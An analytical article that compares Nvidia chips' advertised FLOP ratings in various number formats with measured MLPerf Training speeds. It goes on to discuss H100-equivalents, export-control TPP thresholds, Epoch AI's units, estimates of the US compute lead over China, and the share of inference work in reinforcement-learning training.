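
Tokens per second doesn't measure how much a model learns from each token. MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, times a system until the model reaches a target quality, so its results include the time spent on any extra tokens a format needs. Companies that submit results can choose their own formats and software, so the benchmark compares whole systems and can't isolate the contribution of a chip's rating. The runs are also too short, often a few minutes, to show the loss gaps that appear late in 4-bit training.

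Nvidia made its first 4-bit submissions in November 2025, keeping the last few training iterations in FP8 to recover accuracy. A cluster of 512 GB300 GPUs trained Llama 3.1 405B to the target in 64.6 minutes. That was 1.9 times as fast as 512 GB200 GPUs using FP8 in the previous round, although the GB300's NVFP4 rating is three times the GB200's FP8 rating.

The 1.9-fold gain combines the effects of a new chip, a new format and newer software. Nvidia reports that performance per GB200 GPU on the same model rose 42% between the two rounds, from a system of 2,496 GPUs to one of 2,560, thanks to NVFP4 and better software. Dividing 1.9 by 1.42 leaves a factor of about 1.3 for the GB300 hardware, whose 4-bit rating is 1.5 times that of the GB200. This is approximate because the two comparisons used clusters of different sizes.

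The next round, which MLCommons (2026) released in June 2026, added pretraining runs of two mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that the GB300 is up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale. That is slightly more than the ratio of the chips' 4-bit ratings, while their BF16 and FP8 ratings are identical.

The speedup from one chip to another can exceed the ratio of their FLOP ratings because the ratings leave out other differences between the chips. The GB300 has 1.5 times the memory of the GB200 and a higher power limit. With more memory, a GPU doesn't have to discard intermediate results and recompute them, and a developer can split the model among fewer GPUs, which cuts communication. Nvidia's chart of these gains also mixes entries from two rounds, so newer software may account for part of some of the gains.

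A job that can't use the extra memory may gain much less. Hu's fastest MXFP4 recipe reached 39,300 tokens per second on a B300 (the standalone version of the GB300's chip), only 4% more than on a GB200. The B300's 4-bit rating is about a third higher than the GB200's, but its BF16 rating is 10% lower.

Rubin made its debut in version 6.1, in November 2026. On DeepSeek-V3, 1,024 Rubin GPUs reached the target in 4.14 minutes and 1,024 GB300 GPUs in 8.03, a speedup of 1.94 that Nvidia (2026) rounds to 2. The gains on the other six tests were smaller:

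| Test | Kind of training | GPUs in each system | Rubin's gain over GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Pretraining | 1,024 | 1.94 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Pretraining | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pretraining | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | Fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 | Image generation | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4 |
| DLRMv4 | Recommendation | 128 | 1.4 |

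Rubin's rating is 1.6 times the GB300's in BF16, 2.3 times in NVFP4 and 3.5 times in FP8. The gain in training speed was below 2.3 times in all seven tests and below 1.6 times in four of them, with a geometric mean of 1.55. The three pretraining tests, which are the most relevant to forecasts of large training runs, had gains of 1.6 to 1.94 times.

The BF16 rating would have predicted Rubin's average gain well, but it wrongly predicts no gain at the previous step. The table below compares the measured gain at each step with the ratio of the chips' dense ratings. The "fastest format" is FP8 for the H100 and NVFP4 for the others.

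| Step | Test | Measured gain per GPU | BF16 ratio | FP8 ratio | Fastest-format ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| GB200 to GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B | about 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GB300 to Rubin | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.94 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

The first row compares 2,560 GB200 GPUs, which finished in 18.79 minutes in November 2025, with an older entry that used the same number of Hopper GPUs. At all three steps, the measured gain lies between the BF16 ratio and the fastest-format ratio.

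Multiplying the three gains gives Rubin about 7.5 times the H100's training speed, or about 6 times if the last gain is 1.6 instead of 1.94. Between the two chips, the BF16 rating grew by a factor of 4.0, the FP8 rating by 8.8 and the fastest dense rating by 17.7. The combined training gain probably overstates the hardware's contribution, because it mixes results from different models and includes software improvements that could have sped up Hopper too.

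Nvidia also quotes Cohere, which reported training three times as fast on GB200 systems, and Thinking Machines Lab, which reported that training and serving were twice as fast on the GB300 as on earlier GPUs. These figures are in the same range as the MLPerf results but are weaker evidence, because Nvidia doesn't describe the jobs or software being compared.

### What holds training speed back

Memory bandwidth limits the speed of many steps in a model because they do very little arithmetic on each number. An activation function, for instance, reads a value from memory, performs a few operations on it and writes it back. Nvidia has lowered Rubin's listed memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second. At 19.2, the chip can read 9.6 trillion BF16 numbers per second. A step that does two operations on each runs at no more than 19.2 teraFLOP/s, about 0.05% of the chip's dense NVFP4 rating.

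Rounding to 4 bits can add to this traffic. In a simple implementation, the GPU writes BF16 results to memory, reads them back to find the largest value in each block, and rounds and packs them for the next multiplication. Hu's custom code finds the largest values, rounds and packs while the numbers are still on the chip.

Rounding to NVFP4 also takes extra time because its FP32 scale depends on the largest value in the whole matrix, so no part of the chip can finish rounding until the maximum from every part is known. MXFP4 needs only the maximum of each block of 32 values, which helps explain why the custom MXFP4 code was 17% faster than the custom NVFP4 code.

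Rubin's memory bandwidth has grown roughly as much as its 4-bit arithmetic speed. The GB300 reads 8 terabytes per second, so it can do 1,875 NVFP4 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Rubin can do about 1,820, or about 1,590 at the bandwidth that Nvidia first listed. But in FP8, the number of operations per byte rises from 625 on the GB300 to 910 on Rubin. Memory bandwidth is therefore more likely to limit FP8 work on Rubin, which is a reason to doubt that many jobs will see the full 3.5-fold gain in the FP8 rating.

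**Communication.** A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so GPUs must exchange data at every training step. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token must travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and back. The speed of these transfers depends on the network, so faster matrix units don't shorten them. Software can run transfers while the GPU computes so that they add less time to each step, and Nvidia reports overlapping nearly all of the expert traffic with computation in its DeepSeek-V3 runs. Faster multiplication makes this harder because it leaves less computing time to overlap with the transfers.

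Large models also run as a pipeline, in which groups of GPUs hold successive layers and pass their results along. The faster groups sit idle while they wait for the slowest one. As the computations get faster, small imbalances between groups take up a larger share of each step.

Communication between GPUs slows training more on larger clusters. Koparkar reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs cut the DeepSeek-V3 time from 16 minutes to about 4, an efficiency of about 97%. CoreWeave trained the model in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300 GPUs in June 2026, only four times as fast as the 1,024 GB300 GPUs in the November round, which implies an efficiency of about 50%. The two entries used different software. Spreading a two-minute job over 8,192 GPUs is also an extreme case, so a real run of several weeks should scale better.

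Lower-precision formats don't speed up softmax, which runs on separate hardware. Nvidia doubled the speed of that hardware in the GB300, which made attention up to 1.3 times as fast in MLPerf. On Llama 3.1 8B, Nvidia also switched the inputs of attention's multiplications from BF16 to FP8. This made the attention code up to 1.3 times as fast and the whole run 5% faster. These speedups imply that attention took only about a fifth of the run time on this model, so even a large improvement there has a limited effect.

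Hu's attention paper reports a Blackwell profile in which the matrix units were active for only 18.8% of cycles. Replacing the softmax results with fixed numbers, which removes the softmax work but gives wrong answers, raised this to 26.6%. The units were still idle most of the time because each multiplication had to wait for another step's results or for space to store its own. Blackwell holds these results in a small on-chip store, which higher FLOP/s doesn't enlarge. The store has room for two sets of scores and two sets of outputs, and the next multiplication can't start until one of these spaces is free.

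Rubin speeds up multiplications kept in BF16 by a factor of only 1.6. In Hu's tests, every run diverged when it used 4 bits for the softmax results and the values, so the final recipe used FP8 for both. But in the GB200 study, keeping the last four of the 32 blocks in BF16 reduced throughput by only 2% and cut the gap in training loss by about a third.

The formula extends to a job with several kinds of work. Each share of the old running time is divided by its own speedup, and the results are added together. Suppose, for illustration, that a job on the GB300 spends half its time on NVFP4 multiplications, 30% on BF16 ones and 20% on transfers between GPUs, which Rubin's links make twice as fast:

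0.5 ÷ 2.33 + 0.3 ÷ 1.6 + 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.50

Rubin would finish this job in half the time, about the same speedup as on DeepSeek-V3. The work in the slower categories alone is enough to reduce a 2.3x advantage in rated performance to a 2x speedup.

### Gains from later software

Supporters of the higher ratings can reply that these are early results and that software improves after a chip ships. For example, in the three months before the June 2026 round, Nvidia raised the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 from 1,298 to 1,648 teraFLOP/s per GPU, a 27% gain, without changing the hardware.

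Nvidia quantifies four of the changes. Running each training step entirely on the GPU, without waiting for the CPU, and merging neighbouring operations gave more than 8%. Faster routing of tokens to experts gave 5%, better overlap of communication with computing gave 8%, and balancing the pipeline gave 4%. Multiplied together, these gains give a speedup of 1.27 times, although Nvidia also credits FP8 attention with a gain it doesn't quantify. On GPT-OSS-20B, the first of these changes alone made training 1.93 times as fast, so immature software can evidently leave almost half of a chip's speed unused on a new model.

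Rubin's results suggest that it has similar room to improve. Five of the seven tests used 72 GPUs or fewer, which fit in one rack, so slow links between racks can't explain the modest gains on them. Rubin's BF16 rating is 1.6 times the GB300's, its memory bandwidth is 2.4 times as high and its links to other GPUs in the rack are twice as fast. A gain of 1.4 or 1.5 times is smaller than all three improvements, so something else limited it, and untuned software is a likely cause. Nvidia says newer software has already shortened Rubin's times on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and DLRMv4, in reruns that MLCommons hasn't verified.

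The reply is weaker as a defence of the rating ratios, because the older chip benefits from new software too. If Rubin's software improved by another 27% while the GB300's did not improve, Rubin's lead on DeepSeek-V3 would grow from 1.94 times to about 2.5 times, slightly more than the ratio of the NVFP4 ratings. If both improved equally, the lead would stay at 1.94 times. Many of the June improvements were general changes to Nvidia's training software, so Rubin's November results probably include them already.

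Even with software gains, chips still run far below their 4-bit ratings. After the improvements, the GB300 sustained 1,648 teraFLOP/s, which is 66% of its BF16 rating, 33% of its FP8 rating and 11% of its dense NVFP4 rating. If Rubin runs 1.94 times as fast, it sustains about 3.2 petaFLOP/s, or 80% of its BF16 rating, 18% of its FP8 rating and 9% of its dense NVFP4 rating. If its speed then doubled, Rubin would still run at less than a fifth of its dense NVFP4 rating.

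A forecaster who applies the usual 30–50% utilization to Rubin's 35 petaFLOP/s assumes 10.5 to 17.5 petaFLOP/s per GPU, at least three times what the DeepSeek-V3 results imply.

### The quarter-of-the-GPUs projection

Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with a quarter of the GPUs that Blackwell needs. The comparison makes sense only for equal training times, so it implies that each Rubin GPU does four times the work of a Blackwell GPU. The dense NVFP4 rating rose less than fourfold, even from the GB200 to Rubin.

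A system with fewer GPUs loses less time to communication. When Nvidia went from 512 to 5,120 Blackwell GPUs on Llama 3.1 405B, it kept 85% of the ideal speed. At that rate, a cluster with four times as many GPUs keeps about 91%, so the smaller Rubin cluster has a speed advantage of about 1.1 times.

Rubin's measured gain of 1.94 over the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3 then becomes about 2.1, so it would need another factor of 1.9 to reach four. If the GB300 is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, as Nvidia reports, Rubin's gain over the GB200 is about 3.4. Reaching four would then take another factor of 1.2, which is less than the GB300 gained from three months of software work. But this assumes that the GB200 gets no faster in the meantime, and the 1.6 is the best result from a set of tests.

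A much larger model might favour Rubin more. Rubin's biggest gain in MLPerf came on the largest model, DeepSeek-V3, and a model with 10 trillion parameters would put more strain on memory and on the links between GPUs, both of which improved more than BF16 speed did. But DeepSeek-V3 is about 15 times smaller than such a model, so this is a long extrapolation. The DeepSeek-V3 comparison also used the most GPUs, which could account for some of its larger gain.

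The projected gain over the GB200 is plausible, but the projected gain over the GB300 is hard to reconcile with published results. Training a model with several trillion parameters on both the GB300 and Rubin, with each run tuned by its own engineers, would be a much better test. Until that happens, a forecaster would do better to use the measured pretraining gains of 1.6x to 1.94x over the GB300.

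## H100-equivalents and other common units

A forecast of total AI compute has to add up chips of many kinds, so forecasters usually pick one chip as a yardstick and express the others as multiples of it. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's rating ÷ H100's rating)

One Rubin GPU equals anywhere from 4 to 25 H100s, depending on which rows of the data sheets go into the formula:

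| Rubin rating (petaFLOP/s) | H100 rating (petaFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents per Rubin | Rubins in 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, 4 | BF16, 0.99 | 4.0 | 247,000 |
| FP8, 17.5 | FP8, 1.98 | 8.8 | 113,000 |
| Dense NVFP4, 35 | FP8, 1.98 | 17.7 | 57,000 |
| Sparse NVFP4, 50 | FP8, 1.98 | 25 | 40,000 |

The ratios of 4.0 and 8.8 each compare Rubin and the H100 in the same format. The ratio of 17.7 compares Rubin's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed because the H100 has no 4-bit matrix units. That is defensible as a comparison of the fastest dense arithmetic each chip offers. The ratio of 25 is harder to defend because it also divides a sparse rating by a dense one. Dividing by the H100's sparse FP8 rating of 3.96 petaFLOP/s would halve it to 12.6.

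### Total processing performance

US export rules use a unit that takes account of the number format. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, originally measured chips by multiplying bits by "TOPS", or trillions of operations per second. Companies complained that the rule did not define an operation and that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed that the term was ambiguous. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old measure with total processing performance, or TPP:

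TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions, so 2 × MacTOPS is the ordinary rating in teraFLOP/s. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall under the main control whatever their size. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 also fall under it if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough.

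BIS also specifies which data sheet figure to use. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them. If it handles both sparse and dense matrices, only the dense rate counts. BIS assumes the peak rate is the highest rate the manufacturer advertises, so a company can't argue that its chip runs more slowly in practice.

For Rubin, the calculation is:

- BF16: 4,000 × 16 = 64,000
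- FP8: 17,500 × 8 = 140,000
- NVFP4: 35,000 × 4 = 140,000

Rubin's TPP is therefore 140,000, which is 8.8 times the H100's 15,832. Comparing FP8 ratings gives the same ratio because Rubin's NVFP4 rate is exactly twice its FP8 rate, so both formats produce the same TPP. The GB300's NVFP4 rate is more than twice its FP8 rate, so its TPP is 1.5 times the GB200's even though the two chips have the same FP8 rating.

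The table below expresses each chip as a multiple of the H100. The last row is the product of the MLPerf Training gains from the previous section.

| Unit | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 rating | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| FP8 rating | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Fastest dense rating | 5.1 | 7.6 | 17.7 |
| TPP | 2.5 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| Measured training speed | 3.0 | about 3.9 | 6 to 7.5 |

TPP comes closest to the measured speeds overall, which is surprising for a unit that regulators designed to catch powerful chips. This may be partly luck, because the measured speeds also depend on software, memory and power, which TPP ignores. The fastest dense rating overstates every chip's speed by a factor of 1.7 to 3.

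BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and better memory, is below the TPP limit, while Rubin's TPP is 6.7 times the limit.

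The other rule, in force since 19 November, covers chips that stay outside China but serve Chinese customers over the internet. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the export rules by renting computers in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), adds that linked data centres count as one.

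A customer reaches 12 million TPP with 758 H100s, 300 GB200 GPUs, 200 GB300 GPUs or 86 Rubins. By the measured speeds above, 86 Rubins train about as fast as 510 to 640 H100s, so the limit is somewhat tighter for customers who rent the newest chip. It is much tighter for those who train in BF16, where 86 Rubins match only about 350 H100s.

### Epoch AI's move to 8-bit ratings

Epoch AI's standard number format has become shorter over time. Its 2023 hardware study measured long-run trends in FP32. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, used dense 16-bit ratings by default. It lists Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 Hopper GPUs, at 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 1 petaFLOP/s per chip.

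The researchers gave two reasons against using each machine's highest rating in any format from 8 to 32 bits. Few developers trained in 8 bits in the early 2020s, so the highest rating would have made machines from that period look more powerful than they were in practice. A forecast based on the trend in highest ratings would also assume that developers keep moving to shorter formats, which the researchers did not want to predict. They acknowledged that 16-bit ratings miss real gains from shorter formats, but found the trends in 16-bit and highest ratings mostly consistent. Both objections now apply to 4-bit ratings.

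Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses 8 bits instead. It calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because, as it understands it, 8-bit formats are now widely used for inference and for training at major AI labs. It chose the H100 because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because a count of familiar chips is easier to grasp than a total of operations per second.

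Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations doubled the rated FLOP/s of Hopper clusters but left their H100-equivalents unchanged. Colossus is still 200,000 H100-equivalents, but its rating rises from 2.0 × 10²⁰ to 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A chart that combines the 2025 study's FLOP/s figures with newer 8-bit ones would show a doubling caused only by the change in precision.

In 2025, Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would reach 2 × 10²² FLOP/s with 2 million chips, or 10 petaFLOP/s per chip. The forecast is in 16-bit FLOP/s, and Rubin's comparable BF16 rating is 40% of the projected per-chip figure. Using Rubin's dense NVFP4 rating instead, which is 3.5 times the projected figure, could make the forecast seem to have come true four years early.

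An H100-equivalent is also only as reliable as the performance rating used to calculate it. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy, and Pilz and colleagues cite AMD's MI300X as a cautionary example. The MI300X has a higher theoretical speed than the H100, but SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale training because of its software.

### When the choice of format matters

Epoch AI says that the choice between 8-bit ratings, ratings in other formats and TPP does not matter in most cases, because a chip's peak speed usually scales inversely with bit width. If it always did, every chip's BF16 rating would be half its FP8 rating, and its 4-bit rating would be twice its FP8 rating.

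| Chip | BF16 ÷ FP8 | Dense NVFP4 ÷ FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.50 | no 4-bit units |
| GB200 | 0.50 | 2 |
| GB300 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Rubin | 0.23 | 2 |

The two exceptions, the GB300 in NVFP4 and Rubin in BF16, cover many chips. The B300 family had reached two-thirds of Blackwell sales by late 2025, according to Epoch AI, and most forecasts now need to count Rubin.

If a company owns equal numbers of GB300 and Rubin GPUs, Rubin supplies 62% of its compute in BF16, 78% in FP8 and 70% in NVFP4. That spread is small enough for a rough estimate of the fleet's size, but too large for an estimate of how fast the fleet grew when the Rubins arrived.

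A chip that follows the rule may still be in the same fleet as a chip that lacks the format. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Hopper GPUs supplied over 70% of Colossus's computing power in June 2025. It counts 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 GB200 GPUs, all in FP8. Counting both in BF16 gives the same share, but counting the GB200s at their dense NVFP4 rating and the Hoppers in FP8 lowers the Hopper share to 57%.

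The phrase "8-bit operations" can also mislead. Epoch AI's definition accepts either FP8 or INT8, the 8-bit integer format. The two ratings are the same on the H100, but Rubin's INT8 rating is only a seventieth of its FP8 rating. Using the INT8 rating for every chip would therefore count a Rubin GPU as about an eighth of an H100.

### A Google chip beside an Nvidia one

Epoch AI rates the TPUv7, one of Google's in-house AI chips, at about 2.3 H100-equivalents, which implies a dense 8-bit speed of about 4.6 petaFLOP/s. IFP reports that TPUs do not support 4-bit training, so the TPUv7 has no figure to compare with Nvidia's NVFP4 training row.

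How many TPUv7s one GB300 GPU is worth depends on how a forecaster fills the gap:

| Comparison | TPUv7s per GB300 GPU |
|---|---|
| 8-bit speed on both | 1.1 |
| TPP, using the TPU's 8-bit speed | 1.6 |
| Nvidia's dense 4-bit speed against Google's 8-bit speed | 3.3 |
| Nvidia's sparse 4-bit speed against Google's 8-bit speed | 4.4 |

The chips are close to equal for a developer who trains in FP8 on both. A developer who trains in NVFP4 on the GB300 should get more out of it, but probably much less than 3.3 times as much, because measured speedups fall far short of ratings. Copying the largest dense number from each company's data sheet will therefore understate Google's share of the world's compute.

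### Comparing chip supply with training runs

Forecasts of chip supply and figures for the compute that large models have used are usually in different units, even when both appear to be in FLOP. Comparing them directly can therefore mislead, for example when estimating how many such models the industry could train in a year.

Epoch AI counts 4-bit and 16-bit operations alike in its totals for training runs, so a run of 10²⁷ operations gets the same entry whether it uses BF16 or NVFP4. But at 40% utilization, the BF16 run would take 7.2 million Rubin GPU-days and the NVFP4 run 830,000.

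Chip supply in Epoch AI's H100-equivalents is an 8-bit speed. Converting it into training compute takes one more factor than the usual identity:

training compute = H100-equivalents × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × r × utilization × time

Here r is the chip's rating in the format the run uses, divided by its 8-bit rating. These are the ratios in the table of formats above. One million H100-equivalents running for 100 days at 40% utilization give:

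| Chips in the fleet | Format of the run | r | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | FP8 | 1 | 6.8 × 10²⁷ |
| H100 | BF16 | 0.5 | 3.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Rubin | BF16 | 0.23 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Rubin | NVFP4 | 2 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| GB300 | NVFP4 | 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ |

The largest figure is 13 times the smallest, although every row describes the same supply of H100-equivalents. Assuming 40% utilization in every row overstates the spread, because real jobs use a smaller share of a chip's rated speed when the rating is higher. Using measured speeds avoids this problem. At the speeds measured on DeepSeek-V3, about 1.65 petaFLOP/s for the GB300 and 3.2 for Rubin, a million H100-equivalents would do 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if they were GB300s and 3.1 × 10²⁷ if they were Rubins.

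A GB300 fleet with the same number of 8-bit H100-equivalents does 1.8 times as much training as the Rubin fleet. A supply forecast in that unit will therefore overstate growth in training capacity as Rubins replace GB300s, unless Rubin's software improves much faster than the GB300's.

The mistake can also happen in reverse, when someone infers a model's training compute from the chips its developer used. Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it expects the true value to lie within a factor of three. Rubin's BF16 and dense NVFP4 ratings differ by a factor of 8.75, so if a training run's format is undisclosed, assuming the wrong one could by itself put the estimate outside that range.

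Legal compute thresholds also depend on how operations of different precision are counted. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, and sets no minimum bit length. A 4-bit operation therefore counts as much as a 16-bit one, whereas TPP gives it a quarter of the weight.

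The EU's approach stops developers from avoiding the threshold by training the same model in a shorter format. Its drawback is that the threshold takes less and less hardware to reach. On Rubin at 40% utilization, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 72,000 GPU-days in BF16 and 8,300 in NVFP4.

### The estimate of the US lead over China

IFP's December 2025 report estimates that the US would have 21 to 49 times as much 2026-produced AI compute as China if the US exported no AI chips there and nobody smuggled any in. The low estimate uses the FP8 performance of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the high estimate uses their FP4 performance. An earlier IFP report used TPP and estimated a ratio of 31.

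Switching from FP8 to FP4 raises only the American side of the ratio, because Huawei's chips have no 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, but the American lead grows by a factor of only 2.3. If the other American chips gained nothing, chips with the threefold gain would have to make up about two-thirds of American FP8 compute. Google's and Amazon's chips could account for much of the other third, since IFP says neither supports 4-bit training.

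This breakdown also roughly reproduces IFP's TPP figure of 31. Halving the bit length halves the weight of each operation, so a threefold gain in speed becomes a 1.5-fold gain in TPP. Applying that gain to two-thirds of the compute raises the lead from 21 to 28.

IFP expected the true figure to fall between the two ends of the range because companies would only partly use Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic. Industry experts had told IFP that no AI company was yet taking advantage of it in training. Nvidia has since pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra with real 4-bit multiplications, which is a reason to use a figure above 21.

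The measured speeds are a reason not to move all the way to 49. Replacing the threefold gain in the breakdown above with the GB300's measured 1.9-fold gain over the GB200 in MLPerf Training gives a lead of about 34. That is probably still too high for training, since part of the 1.9-fold gain came from newer software, and it is weak evidence about inference.

The lead also depends heavily on exports. IFP estimated that unrestricted sales of the H200 would shrink it to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and how far companies adopt FP4. A BIS rule issued the following month allows H200 sales case by case and caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to American customers. The no-exports scenario is therefore better read as an upper bound on the lead.

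IFP now cautions that TPP can mislead when used to compare chips of different generations, because many workloads can't switch between number formats as freely as the formula implies. A developer who trains only in FP8 gains nothing from the extra 4-bit speed that raises the GB300's TPP to 60,000. This objection is stronger for the fastest dense rating, which counts operations in short formats at full weight.

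### Counting information instead of operations

A more radical proposal is to measure how much information a chip processes, in bits per second, instead of counting operations. It borrows from information theory, which engineers use to rate communication links. A calculation removes uncertainty about its result, and under this proposal the chip's work is measured by the amount of uncertainty removed.

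For example, suppose a rounded result can take any of the fifteen values in Nvidia's 4-bit format. If all fifteen are equally likely, the result carries log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits. If the result is zero half the time and otherwise equally likely to be any of the other fourteen values, it carries 2.9 bits. If one of the inputs is known to be zero, the product is always zero and carries no information.

This would settle some of the arguments about ratings. Skipping a multiplication by a known zero would not count as computation, so there would be less reason to use sparse ratings. Using a longer number format than necessary would not raise the count either. Under a bit-weighted count like TPP, a program that uses 64-bit arithmetic on numbers that fit in 4 bits scores 16 times as much per operation as one that uses 4-bit arithmetic, but it processes no more information.

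The main difficulty is that the measured work depends on the data. The same chip doing the same number of multiplications scores 3.9 bits per result on one job and 2.9 on another, so the work done can't be calculated from a data sheet alone. A manufacturer could publish only an upper limit, the most information its chip could process with ideal inputs. Forecasters would need a utilization figure to convert that limit into work done. Measuring utilization would require recording the distribution of values inside a real training run, and AI developers seldom disclose even the number format.

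Information is also a doubtful measure of an operation's usefulness. Multiplying by random weights can produce results as varied as multiplying by trained ones. A 16-bit result can carry four times as much information as a 4-bit one, but the training experiments suggest that a 4-bit operation is well over half as useful as a 16-bit one.

Others would model each type of chip separately instead of using a single unit. Some newer chips store data in fast on-chip memory and have no high-bandwidth memory, so neither an H100's FLOP/s nor its memory bandwidth predicts their performance well. Modeling each type separately could describe the hardware better, but it requires separate measurements for every design, and the forecaster must still decide how to add the results together.

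## Inference work inside AI training

Much of what AI companies now call training is running a model rather than adjusting its weights. In reinforcement learning, the model generates thousands of answers before each weight update. Developers also run models to generate training data and test new versions. All of this is inference, for which Nvidia advertises 50 petaFLOP/s on Rubin. A forecaster who looks only at pretraining speeds may therefore miss much of what the chips will do.

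Published measurements support the claim that generating text takes a large share of training time. They give much less support for using the 50 petaFLOP/s figure to measure that work, because memory usually limits how fast a chip can generate text.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning teaches a model by trial and error. *RollPacker* (2025) and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describe the same cycle:

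1. The model writes several answers to each problem in a batch. Researchers call this a rollout. A typical run on a 32-billion-parameter model produces about 8,000 answers per cycle.
2. Software scores the answers. It may check a number against the known solution, run code in a sandbox or ask another model to judge.
3. The trainer runs a forward and a backward pass over the answers and adjusts the weights to make good ones more likely.

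Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem and gets one right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. In its simplest form, GRPO, a popular training method, subtracts the average from each score, giving +0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The update then makes the right answer's tokens more likely and the wrong answers' tokens less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

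The new model then writes a new batch of answers, since the old ones came from a model with different weights. Pretraining doesn't require this extra computation, because its text stays the same throughout.

Synthetic data also requires generation, but not in a loop with training. For example, a developer has a model write worked solutions, discards the bad ones and trains on the rest. Writing the solutions is inference, and the training that follows is ordinary training. The solutions remain usable after the model is updated, so the developer can generate them once and use them in many runs. Evaluation is inference too, because the developer runs each new version of the model on test tasks and scores the results.

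### Formats for each step

| Work | 4-bit arithmetic | Rubin's sparse mode |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers for reinforcement learning | Usable if the probabilities stay close to the trainer's | Untested on the same condition |
| Scoring with a model | Usable | Possible |
| Scoring with rules or code | Mostly runs on CPUs | Mostly runs on CPUs |
| Updating the weights | Usable for many layers, alongside BF16 and FP32 | No announced method |
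| Writing synthetic data | Usable | Possible |
| Evaluation | Usable, ideally in the format the released model will use | Possible, with the same proviso |

The generator has to agree with the trainer because the update typically compares how likely the model is to write a token now with how likely it was when it wrote the answer. If the generator rounds to 4 bits and the trainer doesn't, they are slightly different models, and the rounding error affects the comparison. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists this agreement as a requirement and calls it rollout-training consistency.

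Small rounding errors add up over a long answer. If rounding shifts each token's probability by a random 1%, the probability of a 1,000-token answer shifts by about 32% (1% × √1,000). The trainer can recompute the probabilities with another forward pass, but the answers still come from the rounded model. Another option is to train with the same rounding as the generator. Moonshot used MXFP4 for Kimi K3's expert weights in post-training, which would have this effect if its generators also used MXFP4.

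Rubin's sparse mode is another source of disagreement. A model can get the same benchmark score while assigning somewhat different probabilities to its tokens, so Nvidia's benchmark results don't show whether the mode is safe for reinforcement learning. The mode is easier to justify for generating synthetic data, because developers can filter out bad text.

### How much of the work is generation

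The lowest published share comes from a small experiment in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), where a 1.5-billion-parameter model running on four older Nvidia A40 GPUs spent at least 50% of its training time generating answers. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation takes up to 70% of compute when answers can run to 16,000 tokens. In a *RollPacker* test where another model judged the answers, generation took 71% of the time, scoring took 7%, and weight updates took 22%.

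The survey collects earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, more than 90%. All are for synchronous training, in which the trainer waits for every answer to finish. One slow answer can hold up the whole cycle, so part of the generation time is spent waiting.

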